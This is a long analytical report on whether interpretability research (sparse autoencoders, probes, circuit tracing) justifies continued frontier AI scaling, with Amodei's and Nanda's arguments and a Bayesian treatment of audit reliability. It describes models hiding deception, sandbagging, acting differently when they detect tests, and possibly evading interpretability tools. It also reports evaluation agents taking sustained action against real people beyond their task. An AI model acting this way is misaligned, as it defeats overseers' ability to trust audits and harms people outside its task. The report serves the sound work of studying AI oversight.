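# Interpretability progress as a justification for continued frontier scaling

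## Background: opaque models and the attempt to see inside them

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations, not only from its inputs and outputs. In recent years, some developers have used it to justify building more capable models, arguing that the tools for understanding those models are on the way. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The essay set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To judge the argument, a reader needs to know why understanding a model requires looking inside it, and what researchers find there.

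### Why a trained model is opaque

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Training starts from random values. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers choose the data, the general layout of the network and the algorithm. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the network itself learns the capabilities, and that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

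In Amodei's example of ordinary software, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and another programmer can find the lines responsible. A language model that summarises a financial document has no such lines. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who controls the water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

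Engineers at the company that trained a model can print out every weight and repeat any computation exactly, but they lack an explanation of what the weights do, and that explanation may be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a toy network trained on a single simple task, modular addition, which is the kind of sum one does on a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

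### What researchers look for

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations change with every input. Most interpretability research consists of analyzing them.

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, which outputs one number. This worked fairly well in the image models of the 2010s. Amodei recalls a neuron that responded to cars, partly by detecting the wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and the concepts overlap.

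Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for concepts. A layer's activations can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point along one direction might mean "more about the Golden Gate Bridge", and moving it along another "more hesitant". The farther the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Anthropic tested the bridge example by artificially turning up that feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. The idea has held up well in practice, but some models represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

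A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling overlapping features apart. It is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the model under study. Its first half takes a list of activations, h, and turns it into a much longer list of strengths, a₁ to aₙ, nearly all of which training pushes to zero. Its second half holds one direction, d, for each strength, and tries to rebuild the original from the few that remain:

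h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

If the rebuilt version is close to h and only a handful of strengths are active, researchers hope that each direction d is a feature. To find out what a direction means, someone has to read the passages of text on which it is most active. With millions of features to interpret, researchers usually give that job to another AI model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

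The reconstruction loses information, sometimes a lot. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced some of the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Features can also have unexpected gaps. One that appears to mean "begins with the letter e" may not activate on "elephant", because the elephant feature has absorbed that case. The features found also depend on the training data. Autoencoders trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. This makes autoencoders harder to use as a safety check, because when no feature for a fault appears, the model may be free of the fault or the autoencoder may have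 missed it.

A probe is a simpler instrument, a small classifier that researchers train to predict from the activations alone whether a chosen concept is present. To build one for falsehood, a researcher could feed a model several thousand statements already labelled true or false, record the activations for each, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. The probe then classifies a new statement by whether this sum is high or low. Probes take little compute and run quickly, but they find only concepts that someone has labelled. They also pick up correlations, and the activations may contain information that the model does not use. A successful probe is therefore a reason to investigate further but does not prove how the model reaches its answers.

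Features and probes show what is present in a model at some moment. A circuit is a set of features that act on each other to produce a result, so it shows how one thing leads to another. In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the phrase or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

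To find out, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, made of 30 million features, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". Because the stand-in is only an approximation, the researchers then tested these links by intervening in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the intermediate step, although it also used a memorised shortcut.

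The circuit does not seem to be unique to one company's model. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of tracing, cites very similar circuitry that Arora and colleagues found in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. But the Dallas example is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on those it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

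### Frontier scaling and misalignment

Frontier scaling is the building of successively more capable AI models at the leading edge, with more computing power, more data and better methods. At the end of 2026 the companies at the front are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do not wait long between models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the newest with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, and with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. (Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that Anthropic has approved.)

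The worry about scaling most relevant to this report is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developers did not intend. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it gave deception and cooperation with a user's misuse as examples, and reported a low level of both. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. It gave them internet access to match what a real attacker has. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that some of the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and noted that this was one of several such incidents across the sector.

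The agents in that account overstepped their job in plain view of anyone who read the logs, and their behavior can be explained without a hidden motive. Amodei is more troubled by the possibility that training could unintentionally produce a model able to deceive people and inclined to seek power. Writing in 2025, he acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of this outside artificial experiments, and he had some sympathy both for those who found the theoretical case compelling and for those who found it laughable. He thought the dispute had stayed stuck partly because models are opaque, so nobody could catch one thinking deceptive or power-seeking thoughts.

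### Checking a model from outside and from inside

Developers look for misalignment mainly through audits, which are structured searches for hidden faults in a model, usually before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) distinguishes audits from monitoring a model in use and from investigating an incident afterwards. Developers publish audit results in a system card, a long document released alongside a new model. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers topics such as biological weapons, honesty and attempts to escape a closed test environment, and includes a large automated audit of the model's behaviour.

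A system card contains many measurements, but someone still has to interpret them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds remain "a function of vibes". He said the company gathers the data, sees the numbers rise, and makes a judgement. He thought most of those judgements were good, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low.

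Most of the evidence in an audit comes from black-box methods, which study a model's outputs and behavior. White-box methods, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, examine its activations or weights. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is also an output, and Sharkey and colleagues point to several experiments in which it did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. White-box work needs access to the weights, which for most frontier models means working at the developer or with its permission.

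Black-box testing is good enough for many faults. If a model is bad at arithmetic, a few hundred sums will expose it. Deception is harder to detect, because an honest model and one that behaves well only under observation will give the same answers in a test. Amodei compares it to finding out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking them. The way the person answers may reveal something, but it would be foolish to rely on it. Sharkey and colleagues add that a model might underperform on purpose to seem less capable, and that the problem grows if training rewards a model for seeming to have the properties the test looks for. White-box methods are attractive because the honest model and the deceptive one ought to differ somewhere inside. Anthropic's interpretability team says its purpose is to find problems "that are hard to see from the outside".

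The evidence that models now notice tests comes partly from white-box work. For its Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator examine the behavioural audit transcripts with interpretability tools, and a judge score each one for signs that the model privately believed it was being tested. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found such signs and linked them to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, which is two months older. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objected that the company gave almost no estimate of how this awareness had changed the model's behaviour, for better or worse. The objection seems fair. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway, and the score is one judge's reading of imperfect instruments. But a behavioural audit is weaker evidence of what a model will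 do elsewhere when the model so often acts on the belief that it is being audited.

White-box methods could in principle supply the missing evidence, and developers who expect them to mature in time cite that prospect to defend building the next model. Their critics reply that counting on a future safeguard can lead people to take more risk now, a problem related to what economists call moral hazard. The two sides disagree about whether understanding that does not yet exist can justify building more capable models today.

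## The argument and its premises

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* is an appeal for more research. He never set out the justification as a formal argument, so a reader has to piece together the case for continuing to build from remarks in the essay, its footnotes and his later writing. The case begins with his view, formed over a decade in the field, that AI progress is "inexorable" but people can influence the order in which developers build things. He wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Interpretability is one way to steer, and he hoped that researchers would learn to see inside models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

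### The three dates

Whether things are likely to happen in that order depends on three forecasts in the essay. The first is the detection goal, which Anthropic set itself for 2027. The second is for an "MRI for AI", a diagnostic scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. These faults include tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Amodei would "bet strongly" on having such a scan within 5 to 10 years. The third forecast is for powerful AI, his term for systems that match or exceed top human experts in most fields and can work autonomously in large numbers, which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

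| Milestone | Forecast in April 2025 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| Detection goal | by 2027 | 2027 |
| Full diagnostic scan | within 5 to 10 years | by 2030 to 2035 |

On these dates the full scan comes three to nine years after powerful AI, and only the detection goal falls at about the right time. The scan could still come first if it arrived early and powerful AI arrived late, because 2026 or 2027 was the earliest that Amodei thought powerful AI possible, and 5 to 10 years was the period within which he expected the scan to succeed. Amodei acknowledged the problem. He worried that AI was advancing so fast that "we might not have even this much time", and he called the situation a race. He added that the race is not all or nothing, since each advance in interpretability improves the odds somewhat.

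Amodei's more recent forecasts put powerful AI about a year later than before. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if the scaling trends held for another year or two. These forecasts still put powerful AI well before the interpretability scan.

### The argument in steps

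As a case for continuing to build, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Nobody can stop AI progress, but people can steer it.
2. Researchers can come to understand AI models.
3. That understanding can come in time, before powerful AI.
4. The research needs frontier models to work on.
5. So developers who take care may go on building more capable models.

Amodei himself makes the claims about steering, understanding and timing. The 2025 essay does not include the premise that frontier models are needed or the argument's conclusion, so critics have had to infer both from what he and Anthropic say elsewhere.

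Amodei is most definite that AI progress cannot be stopped. In a footnote he doubts that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, given how much money is at stake, and likens the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects this premise, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation can change where that is. Amodei has since moved some way toward this view. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities, though two months later he still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". This leaves the narrower claim that nobody can stop AI progress altogether. But if developers can slow down, the speed at which they scale is partly their own choice.

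The claims about understanding and timing rest on research into features and circuits, which made Amodei feel that the field was on the verge of a breakthrough. He says cautiously that understanding could come in time, and that more effort would make this more likely. The conclusion needs more than that possibility, because understanding "can come in time" whether the chance is one in ten or nine in ten. A developer who relies on it needs to know how likely it is and how bad it would be if the understanding came late.

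If anything, the 2025 essay weighs against the claim that interpretability research needs frontier models, since Amodei urged academics to join the field partly because much of the work does not take huge computing resources. He comes closest to making that claim in a September 2026 remark that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the day would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The critical essay *Two Anthropics* reconstructs the company's founding strategy from two claims, that labs have to be at the frontier and that competition on safety would lead rivals to improve. The first is a premise about strategy, and a critic who treats it as a premise about what interpretability research needs is going beyond the 2025 essay.

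Amodei did not write in 2025 that interpretability makes scaling acceptable, but he came nearer to that claim in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. There he recalled asking himself whether to work on AI at all, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, the risks can be "very small". On this view, developers may build AI if they are careful, and being careful includes using interpretability.

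### A strong and a weak version

People often confuse two versions of this argument. The strong version is that continued scaling is acceptable because developers expect to achieve adequate interpretability in time. The weak version is that scaling will happen anyway, so researchers should speed up interpretability work.

The two versions have different implications if interpretability falls behind schedule. Someone who holds the strong version loses the reason for scaling and ought to slow down, while someone who holds the weak version only has a reason to work harder on interpretability, since on that view scaling never depended on it. The weak version is much easier to defend because it would be true even if interpretability had only a modest chance of success. But it does not justify scaling, because it explains why interpretability is urgent and not why any particular company should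 add to that urgency by scaling.

In 2025 Amodei mostly argued the weak version. He asked for faster research and for ways to give it more time, but did not commit to holding back a model until interpretability was ready. In one sentence, though, he wrote that powerful AI systems will be so central to the economy and national security, and so autonomous, that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Taken as a condition, this is the strong version, because it would rule out deploying such systems until somebody understood them and would make scaling towards them acceptable only if understanding was on its way.

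The condition is weak, though. Researchers who had found 30 million features in a model were already not totally ignorant of it, so the field may have met the condition before Amodei stated it. He also does not say who would have to refrain from what. He comes closer to a real commitment when he discusses export controls, suggesting that democracies might "spend" part of a lead over China on interpretability before proceeding to truly powerful AI. But a footnote weakens this considerably. In it, he says that a slowdown would be barely possible even with compelling evidence of danger, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. This is circular, because immature tools are unlikely to produce the evidence without which Amodei does not expect anyone to wait for better tools.

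Amodei's position in November 2026 is closer to the strong version, but it is no longer only about interpretability. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Continued building therefore does depend on an expectation of safety. Anthropic's formal commitments have moved in the opposite direction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for which safeguards its models need, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The decision to stop now rests on the company's judgement at the time, with no rule fixed in advance.

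### The race to the top

Even if AI progress will continue regardless, a worried company needs a further reason to join in. Amodei's reason is the "race to the top", which he explains at length in the November essay. He argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the other companies more careful. They can adopt its safety techniques once it publishes them, and they have to match its practices if those practices attract the best researchers. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

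He had already applied the idea of a race to the top to interpretability in 2025. He said Anthropic would try to sell interpretability as a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires them. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. He insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

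Amodei judges the strategy by whether it makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He acknowledges a "real tension". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. Nobody can measure the net effect on risk directly, because there is no world without Anthropic to compare with, so the argument depends on the company's record.

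Calvin's list includes an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the first three were ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. The comment is also hard to reconcile with his November footnote, in which he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He countered Calvin's list with choices that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse and early support for California's transparency law. Mowshowitz accepts that these losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the choice.

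*Two Anthropics* is harsher. It argues that the claim that labs must be at the frontier "is doing fine", but that the claim about raising rivals' standards conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company whose valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion in about five months. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition.

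Anthropic's spending on getting ahead is easy to see, but its influence on rivals is harder to observe, and the account of how recruiting creates that influence comes from Amodei, whose strategy it supports. The account is still plausible, because companies compete for researchers and many researchers care about safety. But the influence would have to be strong to offset a large acceleration, and Amodei does not try to estimate either.

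### Disclosure rules instead of mandatory scans

In 2025, Amodei asked researchers and rival companies to put more work into interpretability. He also asked governments for export controls on chips to China, which might gain a year or two, and for disclosure rules rather than a law requiring every developer to scan its models.

Amodei objected to such a law because the practice was too new. It was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". A company can hardly comply with a duty to run a scan that nobody has defined, but it can report what it does. He therefore wanted companies to publish their safety policies and how they carry them out, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly, so the law would support the race to the top.

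He gave a fuller defence in 2026. In January he warned that rules written too early can impose tests that waste time without making anything safer, which turns people against later, better rules. In June, drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, he wrote that if a developer fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. The figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement, but the problem is real, and revising such a list is much harder for a legislature than for a company.

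The obvious weakness of disclosure is that the developer decides what to disclose. Amodei admitted in September 2026 that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Interpretability results are also hard to assess. A developer could truthfully report that its tools found no sign of deception, but readers would learn little unless they knew how often those tools miss it.

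By then Amodei had decided that transparency was not enough. In June, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, he compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that qualified third parties test the largest ones for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. He did not list an interpretability scan among the proposal's elements, which fits his reasoning in 2025. The dangers had become definite enough to name in a law, but nothing in the proposal suggests that he thought the scan was ready to be made mandatory.

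### One defence among several

*The Adolescence of Technology* gives interpretability a smaller part than the 2025 essay did. Amodei lists four defences against AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. The first is training, in which Anthropic teaches Claude the values set out in a document it calls a constitution. Interpretability is second, the third is monitoring models in use and publicly reporting problems, and the fourth is coordination through industry and law. He wants several independent defences because any of them may fail. The passage on interpretability contains no deadline, but this part of the essay does include a dated goal for training. Anthropic hoped to reach the point during 2026 where Claude almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution.

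Even so, Amodei thinks that interpretability, unlike the other defences, could in principle let researchers work out what a model would do in situations they cannot test. He compares this to opening a watch that still ticks normally and finding the part that will break next month. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, and the model became more misaligned.

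Amodei also wants to keep interpretability separate from training. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he compares it to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training so they can check a model on material it hasn't learned from. If developers trained a model directly to produce good results on their interpretability tools, the tools would no longer provide an independent check.

If interpretability is one layer of defence among several, a delay in developing it does less damage to the case for scaling. It is also harder to say what would count against that case, because a developer can answer bad news about one defence by pointing to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, agrees that interpretability should be part of a layered strategy and does not guarantee safety by itself. The review adds that interpretability may prove unnecessary if developers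 find another way to guarantee that a system is safe, and reports that AI safety researchers have not agreed on whether that will happen.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has described a similar use for interpretability but has not used it to argue for scaling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published the same month as Amodei's essay, suggested that an exhaustive analysis of a model's internals could be the final check before deployment. It added that interpretability seemed "very far" from the confidence this would require, and gave no year for reaching it. That December, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the company's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems.

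Anthropic's interpretability team later made a comparable change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had long been to understand neural networks fully, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither company has necessarily given up on a full scan, but the teams best placed to build one are now putting more of their effort into other work.

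OpenAI's version of the argument uses a different safeguard. The company has relied heavily on monitoring the reasoning that its models write out. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards as that method becomes less reliable. The company places part of its hope in automated alignment researchers, AI systems that would work on making AI safe. It also lacks a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they have learned to new situations. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家* (2026), Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI.

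This ties safety to scaling more tightly than anything in Amodei's 2025 essay, because people could in principle continue interpretability research without building larger models, but they cannot get help from stronger AI unless somebody builds it. Pachocki, however, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted by The AI Downside in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), summarises OpenAI's position as a promise to hold back further scaling unilaterally when needed, and an appeal for international coordination because the company cannot do it alone.

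## What it would mean to detect most model problems reliably

Amodei stated Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he described no test for it. Two people could look at the same tool at the end of that year and disagree about whether it passes. Before anyone can judge whether Anthropic has met the goal, somebody has to decide what counts as a problem, how often the tool may be wrong and which models it must work on.

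### Reading the goal word by word

Amodei's essay comes closest to listing model problems when it describes the full diagnostic scan, which would cover lying, power-seeking, jailbreaks, the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole, and much more". He does not say whether the detection goal has the same scope. Some of these problems are also hard to count. A weakness to jailbreaks could be one problem, or every prompt that gets past the safeguards could be a separate one. If each prompt counts separately, jailbreaks would outnumber all other problems, and a tool could find most problems without detecting that a model was scheming against its developers. Nobody worried about misalignment would accept that, so the goal needs a separate detection threshold for each kind of problem.

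"Most" is harder to establish, because it is a share of a total that nobody knows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose developers have corrected C failures in an AI model and U failures remain hidden. The AI model's true alignment is C/(C + U). An audit that catches each hidden failure with probability q will find about qU of them, so it reports an alignment of about C/(C + qU). If the audit raises no false alarms, this figure can only match or overstate the true alignment.

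Canale's starting example has 15 corrected failures, 2 hidden ones, and an audit that catches 80% of the hidden failures. The audit would put the share of failures corrected at about 90%, when the true share is 88%. The error is small because the audit is good and few failures are hidden. If 15 failures were hidden and the audit caught only 20% of them, the reported share would be 83% and the true share 50%.

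A real developer does not know the catch rate q either. If an audit finds 12 faults, the total is about 15 at a catch rate of 80% and about 60 at a catch rate of 20%, and the developer cannot tell from the 12 faults which is right. A method that ecologists use to count fish offers a partial solution. Two teams search the model independently. If the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second team caught half of the first team's faults. Its 15 faults are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be roughly 30. But this assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find. The estimate leaves out any fault that neither team's tools can detect, and well-hidden deception is a likely example.

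In 2026, Anthropic ran into the problem of the unknown total in a search that did not depend on interpretability. In July it disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity evaluations, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. Nobody could have known then what share of all the incidents these three represented. Anthropic later reported that an AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and missed some. Staff found the missed transcripts in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

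The goal also doesn't specify which models the tool has to work on. Researchers can study an old model for as long as they like, but a safety check is most useful before a new one is released. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety targets the company has completed or changed, warns that interpretability work on new frontier models might take longer than the time available before release. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks apart. At that pace, if a thorough scan takes three months, the company will have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

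Under the literal wording, faults that interpretability tools detect count as successes even if an ordinary behavioural test would also have found them. That would be a poor measure of tools whose main attraction is that they might find what behavioural tests miss.

The deadline is also ambiguous. "By 2027" strictly means before the year begins, but people often use such phrases to mean any time within the year. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has less than a month left on the strict reading and more than a year on the loose one. The loose reading is fairer because Amodei stated the goal so informally, though a company that wanted others to hold it to the deadline would have given an exact date.

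### What a clean scan is worth

How reliable a scan is depends on two error rates. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of faulty models that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. To interpret a result, one also needs p, the chance that the model was faulty before anyone scanned it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the chance that a model is faulty even though its scan was clean:

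P(faulty | clean scan) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that a model is faulty and passes. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that a model is sound and passes.

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, and 855 of the sound ones pass. A scan with a sensitivity of 60% detects most of the faulty models, in the ordinary sense of "most", but misses 40, so 40 of the 895 models that pass are faulty, or about 4.5%. If the sensitivity is 95%, only 5 of the 860 models that pass are faulty, or about 0.6%.

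| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model with a clean scan is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49 | 5.4% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

A scan that detects just over half of model problems cuts the risk of an undetected problem roughly in half. That might be good enough for a fault such as a habit of flattering users, but a remaining one-in-twenty chance that a model is hiding an intention to sabotage its developers is far too high to clear the model. The remaining risk also adds up over successive releases. If a developer released ten models, each with an independent 4.5% chance of a hidden fault, the chance that at least one was faulty would be about 37%.

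The answer also depends heavily on p. Someone who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being faulty would still put the risk at 5% after a clean result from the 95% scan. People who disagree about how common misalignment is will therefore disagree about how much risk remains after a clean scan, even if they agree about how good the scan is.

A flag is easier to use than a clean scan because it gives evaluators something specific to follow up. The 60% scan flags 60 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so more than four in ten of its flags are false alarms. A flag would therefore be a weak reason to cancel a release but a very good reason to run further tests, which can sort the false alarms from the real ones.

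The calculation also treats each model as either faulty or sound, but the goal is to detect most problems, and one model can have several. If a scan finds four of a model's five problems, it has detected 80% of them, but after the developers fix those four, the one that remains may be the one that matters most.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of the founders of the field, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reach the reliability in the bottom row of that table, at least for superintelligent systems. He was writing in a personal capacity and tentatively suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect black-box methods to reach that level either without a major breakthrough.

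Nanda was criticising a view he used to hold, that developers must look inside a model because a deceptive one can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processes. He agreed that outward behaviour is weak evidence, but objected that people who make this argument hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either.

His first reason was that tools such as sparse autoencoders lose information, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Models seem to contain some clean structure, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb and half-learned special cases. Nanda guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean structure, but he was not sure. He added that a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool cannot read them.

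He also pointed out that researchers have no ground truth, meaning no correct description of what goes on inside a large model to compare an explanation with. They rely instead on substitutes of varying quality. Sharkey and colleagues offer one when they define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. This test is demanding, but researchers can try only a small sample of inputs, and a deceptive model may behave differently on just a few of the rest.

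The hardest part is proving that something is absent. Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for deception by finding one, but to show that it contains none, they have to rule out having missed it. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to do that. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thought that a failure to demonstrate it "tells us little". By Bayes' rule, finding no problem is weak evidence that none exists unless the method's sensitivity is both high and known.

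In principle, researchers could get around this by rebuilding the model from only the parts they understand and running that instead. If the rebuilt model performed as well as the original, it would not matter what the omitted parts contained. Current reconstructions are far too lossy for this, as the GPT-4 test showed. Even a better reconstruction might not be enough, because the exact strengths of its features could carry information missing from their labels, and many parts that each make sense alone can combine in ways that nobody expects.

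Nanda acknowledged that people are bad at forecasting research and said he was not that confident. In particular, he could not reason about what would happen if large numbers of highly capable AI systems worked on interpretability. His argument is also about superintelligence, and he thought earlier systems, though still dangerous, would probably be much easier to evaluate. He could therefore be right, and Anthropic could still meet a modest version of its goal on the models of 2027.

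Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one layer among several. Probes can run continuously and trigger a more resource-intensive check when they fire. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, which makes a behavioural test more informative. And when a model behaves strangely, researchers can use interpretability to find possible explanations, then check them by other means. Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed him, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

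Nanda also corrected himself about Amodei. He had written the piece to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he reread *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he found that Amodei had not explicitly gone that far, so he changed the framing but kept the argument. The correction was right, because Amodei wrote in a footnote that he did not mean to imply that interpretability was the only tool for reducing risk. They still disagree about how reliable interpretability can become. Amodei is more optimistic and is betting on a full diagnostic scan.

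### Why the error rates are hard to measure

Six months later, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined the problem of ground truth in detail for deception, the fault that worries people most, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They point out that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without them, nobody can calculate s or f. They argue that the field lacks such examples of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

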